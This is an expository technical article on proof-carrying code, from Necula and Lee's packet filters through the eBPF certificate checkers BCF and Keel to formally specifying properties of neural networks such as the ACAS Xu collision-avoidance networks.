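# Proof-carrying code and machine-checkable certificates for learned software components

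## Programs, proofs and learned components

Proof-carrying code is a method for deciding whether to run a program from an untrusted source. The source, usually called the *code producer*, sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys certain rules. The recipient, usually called the *code consumer*, checks the proof before running the program. Both names come from Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*. The consumer sets the rules in a *safety policy*, a formal statement of which behaviour it allows, including what the program may assume when the consumer calls it.

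A typical consumer is the kernel of an operating system, the central part that has access to all of the machine's memory. Applications can gain a lot of speed by installing small pieces of their own code in the kernel, but one stray write by that code can corrupt any other program's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, which pick out the network traffic that an application wants.

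Now suppose the stranger's program reads a car's distance sensors and uses a neural network to choose how hard to brake. Stray writes are still a risk to the kernel, and the network hardly changes that. But the consumer presumably also cares whether the car brakes in time. That depends on a long list of numbers produced by training, and no programmer wrote down why those numbers are right.

### Specification and proof

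"Do no harm" is not something a machine can check. A *formal specification* is a statement of required behaviour in a language where every symbol has a fixed meaning. Necula and Lee give a small example. A kernel keeps a table with one entry for each running process, and each entry consists of two memory words, a tag and a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry. In English, the code must leave all other entries alone, it may read the tag but never change it, and it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Write $r_0$ for the address of the entry, $rd(a)$ for "address $a$ is safe to read", $wr(a)$ for "address $a$ is safe to write" and $mem(a)$ for the contents of address $a$. The core of the formal version is then

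$$rd(r_0) \;\land\; rd(r_0 + 8) \;\land\; \big(mem(r_0) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0 + 8)\big)$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\Rightarrow$ means "implies", and the data word sits eight bytes after the tag. Strictly, this formula is what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code. A background rule then obliges the producer to prove $rd(a)$ or $wr(a)$ for every address the program touches. That is why the formula contains no explicit ban on writing the tag: it gives the producer no way to derive $wr(r_0)$, so a program that writes the tag has no proof.

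A *formal proof* is a proof in which every step is an instance of a rule from a fixed list. Hales, in *Formal Proof*, gives the proof that $1 + 1 = 2$ as a miniature. Let $S(n)$ be the number after $n$, so that $1$ is short for $S(0)$ and $2$ for $S(1)$, and define addition by the two rules $n + 0 = n$ and $n + S(m) = S(n + m)$. Then

$$1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.$$

Each equals sign uses one definition or one rule, and nothing in the chain appeals to what anyone already knows about numbers.

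A *proof checker* is a program that accepts or rejects such a chain by comparing each step with the rules. Checking this chain takes four comparisons. The checker does not search, unlike a theorem prover, a program that receives only the statement and must find the proof.

### Finding and checking

The method is attractive because one of those two jobs can be much easier than the other. Someone testing whether 4,294,967,297 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would try 115 primes without success before reaching 641, which divides it. A person who is given 641 needs only one division to show that the number is not prime. With well-chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits, multiplying two factors together is still instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find those factors from the product.

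The number 641 is a small *certificate*, meaning data that a simple program can check to establish a stated claim. The division gives the same result whether the number came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a buggy program. Some claims need longer certificates. Showing that a number is prime, for example, takes a longer argument than showing that it is not, which requires only one factor.

For formal proofs in general, checking a proof differs from finding one in principle as well as in speed. Harrison explains in *Formal Proof* (a separate article from Hales's in the same journal issue) that in standard first-order logic, a program can always decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement. No program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A program can try all possible proofs in order and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the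 search may never stop. Necula makes a more modest claim, basing the division of labour on the intuition that checking a proof "is believed to be much easier" than generating one. The producer therefore generates the proof once, with whatever tools and human help it likes, and the consumer only has to check it.

### What the consumer still has to trust

A certificate is useful only if its checker is correct. *Soundness* means that a checker or verifier never accepts a false claim. For example, a sound checker may contain the rule "from *p implies q* and *p*, conclude *q*". If someone mistakenly entered the rule as "from *p implies q* and *q*, conclude *p*", the checker would accept the argument that six is a multiple of four because multiples of four are even and six is even. Soundness does not require a checker to accept true claims, so a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless.

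In mathematics, an obscure flaw in a proof checker may do no damage for years because nobody is trying to exploit it, but a code producer might try. This is a good reason to keep the checker small. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) makes this one of two conditions for proof-carrying code: the checker should be much simpler than the tool that found the proof, and there should be strong guarantees that the checker's own code is correct.

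The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what the consumer takes it to mean. For the proof of $1 + 1 = 2$, it contains the checker, the compiler that translated the checker, the operating system and processor underneath, and the definitions of $S$ and $+$. Hales reports that the core of HOL Light, a well-known proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, compared with some 283 million in a Linux distribution. People can read 500 lines, but a small core doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bugs. Hales also reports that users of the leading proof systems had found about three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years.

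The consumer does not have to trust the producer or the producer's compiler and theorem prover, which is the main gain over simply believing the producer. Necula says that the consumer must still trust the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of its own safety policy. If the policy for the kernel's table mistakenly contained $wr(r_0)$ instead of $wr(r_0 + 8)$, every proof would still check, but any process with a non-zero tag could overwrite that tag.

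Harrison draws the general situation as a ladder with four rungs: the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, the mathematical model of the system and the actual system. A formal proof joins the two in the middle. Whether the specification captures what people really want, and whether the running machine behaves like the model, are questions that the proof leaves where they were. (He adds, fairly, that testing has the same troubles. Intel engineers came across a division bug in one processor because they were using that processor as the reference for testing its successor.)

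### Signatures, tests and failure rates

Consumers already rely on other kinds of evidence about software, and people easily mistake these for proofs.

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a file and a secret key. It lets anyone confirm that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show what the program does, and a faulty program can carry a valid signature. Necula calls relying on signatures weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people and the compilers they write make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Changing one byte of a signed program invalidates the signature. Changing a proof-carrying program will usually invalidate the proof too, but Necula and Lee point out that the change can go undetected when the altered program still obeys the policy. Such a change is harmless to a consumer who cares only about the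 policy.

A test report covers only some inputs, while the claim that a program is correct covers all of them. Harrison illustrates the danger with an example from number theory. Fermat conjectured that every number of the form $2^{2^n} + 1$ is prime, and he was right for $n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$. For $n = 5$ the formula gives 4,294,967,297, which is divisible by 641, as noted above. Testing is a good way to find errors, but it can rule them out only when every possible input can be tested, and there are usually far too many. A program that takes two 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, which would take about $10^{22}$ years to test at a billion per second.

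A statistical bound estimates how often a program fails. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, provided the inputs in service come from the same source as the test inputs. For many purposes this is the information a user needs. It is less reassuring when an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker needs to find only one that fails.

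### The network and the code that runs it

A *learned component* is a part of a program, here usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that a training procedure has set. The simplest kind of network to reason about is the feed-forward network, in which data pass through a series of layers in one direction only. It is a function $f$ that takes a list of $m$ numbers and returns a list of $n$ numbers. With $L$ layers and an input $x$,

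$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, L-1, \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L.$$

Each $W_i$ is a table of numbers (a matrix) and each $b_i$ is a list of numbers. Together they are the weights. The function ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It acts on each number in the list separately.

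Here is about the smallest example that does anything. It has one input, a middle layer of two units and one output, and all the $b_i$ are zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x = 3$ this gives $3 + 0 = 3$, and for $x = -3$ it gives $0 + 3 = 3$. The network computes the absolute value of $x$. Now change a single weight, the one on the second unit's output, from $1$ to $-1$:

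$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This network returns $x$ itself. The two agree on zero and on every positive number, so a test set without negative inputs could not reveal the difference.

The same program, the *inference code*, evaluates both $f$ and $g$. For each layer, it multiplies by a matrix, adds a list and replaces negative numbers with zero. It is written in an ordinary programming language, and how many times its loops run and which memory addresses it touches depend on the sizes of the matrices, not on the numbers inside them. A producer can therefore use proof-carrying code in its original form to prove that the inference code never reads or writes outside its own memory. The same proof covers $f$, $g$ and a network of the same shape with random weights.

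But suppose the consumer's rule is that the output must never be negative. $f$ satisfies this rule and $g$ does not, but the inference code can't show which is which, so the proof has to use the weights. For $f$ the proof is short: ReLU never returns a negative number, and the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. For $g$ the input $-1$ disproves the claim, which anyone can check by running the network once. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also poses the general problem as whether any input in a given domain violates the specification. As with prime numbers, the hard case is certifying that no such input exists, since an input that violates the specification is its own certificate.

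With two units, it is easy to see why $f$ obeys the rule. In larger networks, such reasons are mostly hard to see. Harrison remarks that programmers write their programs with clear ideas behind them, and a proof about ordinary code can often follow the idea. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that neural networks are commonly seen as programs that "emerge from data via training". Developers turn to training when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general method for computing the outputs from the inputs, and then they often have no formula for the right answer either. However, a proof about the finished weights does not depend on where they came from, so the consumer need not see the training data or trust the training code.

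In a real program, the network $f$ is surrounded by ordinary software. Komendantskaya writes the whole program as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$, where $e$ turns real-world inputs into the numbers the network takes as input, $u$ turns the network's output into a form the program can use, and $s$ is the surrounding program. In the car, $e$ might scale a distance in metres to a number between $-1$ and $1$, and $u$ might turn the network's output into a braking command.

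Memory safety can depend on the weights as well as the code. If $s$ uses the network's output as a position in a table, an out-of-range output causes a memory access outside the table. The producer can prevent this with one line of ordinary code that checks the position against the table's length before using it. The proof then needs only that line, because the program will stay inside the table whatever the network outputs, though it may still pick the wrong entry.

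## How proof-carrying code works and when it succeeds

The policy for the kernel's process table lets a program read both words of its own entry, at $r_0$ and $r_0 + 8$, and write the second if the first is not zero. Suppose a producer sends seven machine instructions that add one to the second word. Necula and Lee work through this example from the policy to the finished proof, and it is small enough to redo by hand.

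### A machine that gets stuck

A proof about a program needs a description of what each instruction does. Necula and Lee wrote their programs for the DEC Alpha processor and described it as an *abstract machine*, a table of rules that gives the next state for any instruction and any current state of the registers and memory. An addition, for example, changes one register and moves on to the next instruction.

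Unlike the real machine, the abstract machine can load from address $a$ only if $rd(a)$ holds and store to $a$ only if $wr(a)$ holds. If the relevant condition fails, no rule gives a next state and the machine is stuck. By definition, a program is safe if it never gets stuck.

The real Alpha makes no such checks and would carry out a stray write. But if a proof shows that every check would succeed, the program behaves the same on the real processor as on the abstract one. The checks can therefore be left out, so the method adds no run-time overhead.

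### Computing what the producer has to prove

Nobody can run the abstract machine from every possible starting state. The consumer instead computes a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The technique goes back to a paper by Robert Floyd from 1967. It works through the program from the last line to the first, and the question at each line is what must hold just before it so that the rest of the program runs without getting stuck. The answer depends on the instruction:

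- Before the final return, nothing has to hold. (A different policy could demand something here, for instance that the program has released a lock.)
- Before an assignment of a value $e$ to a register $r$, the next line's condition must hold with $e$ in place of $r$.
- Before a load from address $a$ into $r$, the next line's condition must hold with $mem(a)$ in place of $r$, and $rd(a)$ must hold too.
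- Before a store to $a$, $wr(a)$ must hold, and the next line's condition must hold for the changed memory.
- Before a conditional jump, the condition at the target must hold if the program jumps, and the next line's condition if it doesn't.

Here is the program, with the result of these rules in the last column. That column is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | What must hold just before the line |
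|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | $r_1 := r_0 + 8$ | $rd(r_0+8) \land rd(r_0+8-8) \land (mem(r_0+8-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8))$ |
| 2 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | $r_0 := mem(r_0+8)$ | $rd(r_0+8) \land rd(r_1-8) \land (mem(r_1-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_1))$ |
| 3 | LDQ r2, -8(r1) | $r_2 := mem(r_1-8)$ | $rd(r_1-8) \land (mem(r_1-8) \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_1))$ |
| 4 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | $r_0 := r_0 + 1$ | $r_2 \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_1)$ |
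| 5 | BEQ r2, L1 | if $r_2 = 0$, jump to line 7 | $r_2 \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_1)$ |
| 6 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | $mem(r_1) := r_0$ | $wr(r_1)$ |
| 7 | L1: RET | return | nothing |

The producer must prove that the policy's assumptions imply the formula in line 1 for every value of $r_0$ and all possible memory contents. Necula and Lee call this statement the *safety predicate*. The proof is short because replacing $r_0 + 8 - 8$ with $r_0$ turns the three parts of the formula into the three parts of the policy's formula.

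That replacement is valid only for numbers that fit in a register. Registers hold 64 bits, so arithmetic wraps around at $2^{64}$. If $r_0$ stood for $2^{64} + 3$, adding 8 and then subtracting 8 would give 3 instead of the original number. The full policy therefore includes the condition that $r_0$ fits in a register, and the proof has to cite it. A checker written for Linux almost thirty years later went wrong because a side condition of this kind was missing.

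Necula and Lee deliberately made the program awkward. It loads the data word before testing whether it may write there, reuses $r_0$ halfway through, and reads the tag through $r_1$. Programmers do such things for speed, and none of them prevents a proof. But if line 5, the tag test, were deleted, line 1 would require $wr(r_0+8)$ unconditionally. The policy grants that only when the tag is not zero, so the shortened program has no proof.

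A simple theorem prover found the proof for the original program automatically. To check it, Necula and Lee encoded formulas and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a formal language in which checking a proof means checking types, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a piece of text. Their checker is about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this proof.

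### Tampering, and loops

The consumer computes the safety predicate itself from the code it receives, then checks whether the accompanying proof proves that predicate. Altering the code therefore usually changes the predicate, so the original proof no longer proves it, and an altered proof is usually invalid or proves a different formula. Any code that still passes the check has a correct proof of its safety predicate, even if an attacker changed both the code and the proof.

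If line 4 added 2 instead of 1, the program would still pass the kernel's check. The last column of the table would stay the same, because no later condition mentions the number about to be stored. The old proof would therefore still fit, the kernel would accept the binary, and the data word would go up by 2. The kernel's policy restricts where programs write, not what they write, so it allows this change even though the result might be wrong for the process that owns the entry.

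All the jumps in this example go forward. With a loop, working backwards from the end would never finish, because the condition at the top of the loop depends on the condition at the bottom and vice versa. The standard remedy is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. For a loop that reads a packet eight bytes at a time, the invariant might be that the current offset is a multiple of eight and lies between zero and the packet's length. The producer supplies an invariant with each loop, and the consumer treats the stretches of code between invariants as separate programs without loops. The consumer needn't trust the invariant, because the producer can't complete the proof without showing that the invariant holds on entry, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify the memory accesses inside.

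Finding invariants is much harder than checking them. Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a network packet's header. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system kernel's version, and its 1,610-byte binary took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They call the need to do this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for assembly programs in general.

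### The packet filters

The main experiment used programs without loops. A packet filter may read the network packet and a scratch area of 16 bytes, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forward, which guarantees that it terminates. Necula and Lee wrote four of them by hand in assembly language (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols):

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Binary (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
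|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, several thousand times longer than checking one, using a theorem prover that its makers admit was a toy. At first, the prover sometimes could not finish a proof until the programmer added a fact of arithmetic. It saved these facts for later sessions and eventually handled most practical filters without help.

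Necula and Lee then compared the filters with three other ways of running untrusted code safely. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was already widely used, interprets the filter one instruction at a time and checks each memory access. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Software fault isolation edits the machine code to insert a check at each memory access that could be dangerous. The proof-carrying filters were about 25% faster than filters protected this way. Modula-3 is a programming language that prevents stray memory accesses, but the kernel has to trust its compiler. It was also slower, partly because its type system cannot express that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. The compiler therefore had to keep checks that the proof-carrying filters could omit because their policy states the minimum length as an assumption.

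The comparison with software fault isolation is fairer than the one with Modula-3. The proof-carrying filters were hand-tuned in assembly, which presumably explains part of their lead over compiled Modula-3 code. For software fault isolation, Necula and Lee started from the same assembly code and added the checks. Those checks enforced a looser limit, though, because they let a filter read anywhere in a block of 2,048 bytes around the packet.

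Proof-carrying code takes time to check a filter's proof before the first packet arrives, but makes up for it by processing each packet faster than the alternatives. For filter 4, the time saved equaled the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network at Carnegie Mellon University carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets would take only about half a minute to arrive.

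### How much each variant trusts

Besides the five pages of C, the consumer has to trust the procedure that computes the verification condition and the list of proof rules. If the procedure did not require $wr(a)$ before a store, every stray write would come with a valid proof. The list of rules grows with the policy. Necula describes a later system, Touchstone, that can check compiled Java programs against Java's typing rules, and its policy contains about 150 proof rules.

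In Necula's comparison, the bytecode verifiers in Java and Microsoft's .NET can count as simple forms of proof-carrying code, because programs arrive with typing declarations that make them easier to check. This takes the producer little extra work, but the consumer has to trust a whole type checker and the software that later compiles the bytecode to machine code. The type system also fixes the policy. It cannot express that an index stays within an array, for instance, so the Java virtual machine has to check that at run time. Typed assembly language attaches type declarations to the machine code itself, so the consumer no longer has to trust the final translation.

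Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel and Amy Felty proposed in 2000, is at the other extreme. The consumer keeps the verifier as small as possible, and the producer has to supply nearly the whole argument. Typing rules must be proved from the definition of the machine instead of being assumed as axioms, so a mistaken rule fails at that point instead of letting bad programs through. However, the proofs are longer and the producer has much more work to do. Touchstone is between the two extremes. Necula concedes that its verifier is more complex than the foundational one and so somewhat less trustworthy, but Touchstone requires less work from producers and scaled to very large programs.

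Proof-carrying code scaled partly because compilers can generate the proofs, as Necula and Lee had suggested in 1996. When a compiler translates a program from a type-safe language, it has the information that shows why the program is safe and can include it in the output as a proof. A prover given only the machine code has to reconstruct that information.

### The revival in Linux

BPF's successor in today's Linux, eBPF, lets users load small programs into the kernel for networking and many other jobs. Before a program runs, the kernel's eBPF verifier must establish that it stays within its memory and terminates. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, points out an advantage of having the kernel both find and check the argument for safety, which is that it need not trust a compiler or any other outside program. The disadvantage is that the kernel must find the argument under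 tight limits on time and memory, and the code that does this has become hard to audit.

To stay fast, the verifier reasons crudely. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, illustrate the result with a program that collects two records of function calls in one buffer of 800 bytes. The first call writes up to 800 bytes at the start of the buffer and returns the number it wrote, say $u$. The second call starts at position $u$ and may write at most $800 - u$ bytes. The second write can't go past byte 800, since $u + (800 - u) = 800$. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each quantity. It records that the position lies between 0 and 800 and that the length lies between 0 and 800, and the fact that one is 800 minus the other is lost. Adding the two ranges gives

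$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600],$$

so the write might end at byte 1,600 as far as the verifier can tell, and it rejects a safe program. Developers then rearrange their source code by trial and error until the verifier accepts it.

A talk at the 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference proposed freezing the verifier and letting applications supply machine-checkable proofs instead. According to Cai and colleagues, that project, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs, and its developers abandoned it.

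The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) is less ambitious. It leaves the existing verifier in place and asks for a proof only where the verifier fails. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, the letter that introduced it to the kernel's developers, explains the procedure. When a check fails, the verifier goes back over the instructions that led to it and writes down exactly what they compute, without approximating. From this it forms a statement saying that the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe. In the buffer example the statement is, in essence,

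$$0 \le u \le 800 \;\land\; u + (800 - u) > 800.$$

The kernel pauses and sends this statement to an ordinary program outside the kernel. The solver cvc5 in that program tries to prove that no value of $u$ satisfies the statement, and writes out the proof. The kernel checks the proof and then continues.

In the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. One step cancels $u$ against $-u$, and the last few derive a contradiction. Other proofs are long even though the reasoning is simple. In one of Sun's examples, a program value can only be 0 or −134, and proving to the verifier that it is not −136 takes 715 steps.

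BCF got 403 programs accepted out of 512 that the verifier had rejected. To check the proofs, the kernel needs a checker with about 5,000 lines of code and 50 proof rules, whereas solvers have more than 500,000 lines. Sun reports proofs between 168 bytes and 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check.

The 79% could be quite different for another collection of programs. Sun kept 512 programs after removing duplicates from 1,588 files, but many of the files come from the same source code compiled with different settings, so the programs don't represent 512 independent reasons for rejection.

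Cai and Nagarakatte also built a variant, Proof-Carrying BPF, that is closer to the original 1996 scheme. Its compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier in advance, finds where verification will fail, and includes all the necessary proofs in the program file, so the kernel never has to pause to request one.

### Thirteen bugs in a checker

In both systems the proofs come from outside the kernel, so safety depends on the checker being correct. Sun had tested BCF's checker on proofs from cvc5, using tools that detect memory errors, and found none. But cvc5 is designed to produce correct proofs, so these tests were unlikely to cover incorrect ones. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while trying to prove the checker correct.

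The worst flaw was that, for some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the proof gave, without checking it. These steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps in 361 files from BCF's own evaluation, and they include one of the 33 steps in the buffer example. The conclusions in those proofs were true, so the flaw caused no harm.

Six more bugs were in the proof rules. One rule simplifies $y \cdot a < x \cdot a$ to $y < x$ when $a$ is positive, which is valid in ordinary arithmetic. But in signed 8-bit arithmetic, $64 \cdot 2$ wraps around to $-128$, so with $y = 64$, $x = 0$ and $a = 2$, the first comparison is true and the second is false. The rule is correct only if the registers are wide enough to hold the products, and BCF's checker did not test for that. Four further bugs came from missing checks elsewhere, and two were memory errors in the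 checker's code.

A single false equation is enough to derive a contradiction, from which one can "refute" any statement, including a true statement that an access is unsafe. Cai and colleagues forged certificates and confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. An attacker could have used such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the statement in question is unsatisfiable. The kernel can't run Lean, so they also wrote the checker in about 6,600 lines of C and proved that the C version accepts nothing that the Lean version would reject. A third proof shows that its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Without this limit, an attacker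 who can't get a false proof accepted might still send a small one that keeps the kernel busy for hours.

The proof that links the C version to the Lean version is 52,398 lines long, about eight lines for every line of C. With this proof in place, a developer adding a simplification rule only has to prove that rule. Cai and colleagues tested this by adding 13 rules, which took a median of 35 lines of Lean each, without changing any C function. Keel's verdicts matched those of BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files, and it rejected the forged certificates. It is also 1.3 times as fast over all the certificates combined, mostly because it stores each formula only once.

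Keel reduces the trusted computing base but does not eliminate it. The consumer still trusts the part of the eBPF verifier that generates the statement to refute. This part is sizeable, since Sun's patches change about 1,400 lines of the verifier's main file. The consumer also trusts the definition of 64-bit arithmetic in Lean, the description of how C and the kernel's own functions behave, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Cai and colleagues proved that their description of C agrees with an established one, so the consumer takes less of that description on trust.

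The AI systems Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, helped write the Lean proofs. This hardly affects whether the proofs can be trusted, because Lean checks every one, and proof-carrying code was designed for an untrusted producer and a trusted checker. The same AI tools also helped write the printing program, which no proof covers, so someone has to read it.

### Linux has not adopted it so far

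None of this appears to be in the standard Linux kernel. Sun submitted the BCF patches in November 2025 as a request for comments, and the last patch enables the feature only for privileged users. In *Re*, Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, said his reply was not yet a review. He asked how the 512 programs related to the roughly 1,500 files in Sun's collection, noted that many of the failures looked alike, and asked which gaps in the verifier caused them. Sun replied with more examples and argued that small improvements to the verifier would not easily fix them. As of February 2026, the thread had no further replies from a maintainer. Cai and colleagues still had to apply BCF's patches to the kernel for their tests, and Fink, in a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, asked the developers whether such a design is plausible at all.

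The developers did adopt a different idea, a tool called Agni that proves the verifier's range calculations are correct. Cai and colleagues report that Agni now runs in the verifier's routine tests. It makes the verifier more reliable without changing the kernel's design, but the verifier still rejects the program with the 800-byte buffer.

### Six conditions

Proof-carrying code worked for the packet filters but not for ExoBPF, and BCF seemed to work until someone examined its checker closely. Six conditions explain these differences, and they apply to any program, including one that contains a neural network.

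1. The consumer can state the policy. For memory safety this is fairly easy, and that is probably why nearly all the successes concern memory safety. It is not trivial even there. Fink calls the shared policy a central design problem for eBPF, because it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and has to keep up as the kernel changes. What the policy omits, the certificate omits as well. A packet filter that accepts all the wrong packets is perfectly safe under the policy of 1996.

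2. The consumer computes the proof obligation from the artefact itself, meaning the very code that it is going to run. A producer who could choose the formula would choose an easy one. BCF's certificates do contain a copy of the statement that they refute, and the checker must compare it with the one that the kernel derived.

3. Someone can find a proof. No method finds one for every safe program, and BCF failed on 109 of its 512. Producers can improve their chances, for example by having a compiler generate the proof or by inserting a run-time check that makes the hard part true by force. The packet filters were short and had no loops, and their proofs needed only simple arithmetic.

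4. Checking is cheap, also when the sender is hostile. The backward rules hide a danger here. A conditional jump copies the condition for the rest of the program into both of its branches, so a program with 30 such jumps in a row can produce a formula with about a billion copies of its last part. Necula and Lee knew that proofs could grow exponentially, and had not met the problem in their own examples. Invariants help, because they cut the program into pieces. For neural networks the basic unit of proof is often a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combines linear constraints into a visible contradiction. One of these is very cheap to check, but a proof may need a great many.

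5. The trusted base is small. Five thousand lines are few beside half a million, and they still held 13 bugs. Komendantskaya's demand for strong guarantees about the checker's own code looks well justified after that. The count should also include everything that prepares the question for the checker, since an error there does just as much damage as an error in a proof rule.

6. The model matches real execution. Necula and Lee's abstract machine leaves out the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts. They did this deliberately, because a complete description of the Alpha would be so complex that nobody could be sure it was right. For memory safety the omission does little harm, but a proof on this machine can't exclude an attack that learns secrets from how long a memory access takes. The guarantee also holds only if the kernel really does call the program with the address of a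 valid table entry in $r_0$. In Linux there is a further gap, because the verifier examines eBPF instructions and the kernel then compiles them to machine code before running them. Fink lists the relation between the two among the questions still to discuss.

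## What can be formally specified about a learned component

In proof-carrying code, the consumer starts by writing down a policy. This is hard to do for a network that looks for stop signs in camera images. As Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a formula for "there is a stop sign ahead" would have to describe every possible stop sign, at every position and angle, in terms of pixel values. Anyone who could write that formula could turn it into a detection program and would not need to train a network.

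This suggests a general argument against certifying learned components:

1. A certificate needs a formal claim.
2. People use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write down the rule.
3. So there is nothing for the certificate to certify.

A formal claim about a learned component doesn't have to give the complete rule for its task. For example, "the output is never negative" is much weaker than "the output is the absolute value of the input", and plenty of useless networks satisfy it. But it is precise, and it is worth proving to a consumer whose program crashes on negative numbers.

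Premise 2 is true of some tasks and false of others. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that researchers had tried to state about networks. It describes formal specification as "very hard, if not impossible" for tasks that imitate human perception. But people have also trained networks to sort lists, and sorting has a complete specification: the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A network that decides on loan applications can be partly specified. Nobody has a formula for the right decision, but most people could name a few things the network shouldn't do. In other cases the rule already exists in full, and the network replaces it because the network is smaller or faster.

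So the conclusion is too strong. What does follow is that, for perception, a certificate can cover only part of what the consumer wants.

### The packet filters had it easier

One reply to the argument is that proof-carrying code never certified usefulness. Necula and Lee's packet filters could select the wrong packets and still pass the kernel's check. By that standard, the producer of a network has to prove only that the inference code is memory-safe, and the user is responsible for what the network computes.

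This is historically accurate, but it won't reassure a passenger in the car. The kernel did not have to check whether a filter's answers were correct, because a wrong answer hurt only the application that had installed the filter. The harm that worried the kernel's designers could happen only through a load or a store, so one policy for those instructions covers every program for the machine, whatever its purpose.

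Whether a network's output is dangerous depends on what the input represents. "Don't brake" is the right output for most camera images but disastrous for a few, depending on what is in front of the car. A policy that rules out the disastrous outputs has to refer to what the inputs and outputs mean, so someone has to write a new policy for each application.

### Bounds on the output: ACAS Xu

Most formal claims about networks have the form

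$$\forall x:\; \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(f(x)),$$

where $\Phi$ picks out a region of inputs and $\Psi$ is a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as exactly such a pair. A *network property* is any formal statement about a network's numerical inputs and outputs, so it includes claims of this form and some others.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Its outputs are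 five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which network to run based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks. With distance $\rho$ in feet and speeds in feet per second, one of them is

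$$\rho \ge 55947.691 \;\land\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145 \;\land\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{score}_{\text{clear}} \le 1500.$$

The intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and much slower, so the score for "clear of conflict" should be fairly low. Writing this down is easy because every symbol on the left is a sensor reading. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Here are some of their other properties:

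| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same region as above; previous advice was a turn | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | False for 35 of 36 networks |
| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, both aircraft fast | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | True for all 42 networks tried |
| Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Ran out of time on the one network tried |
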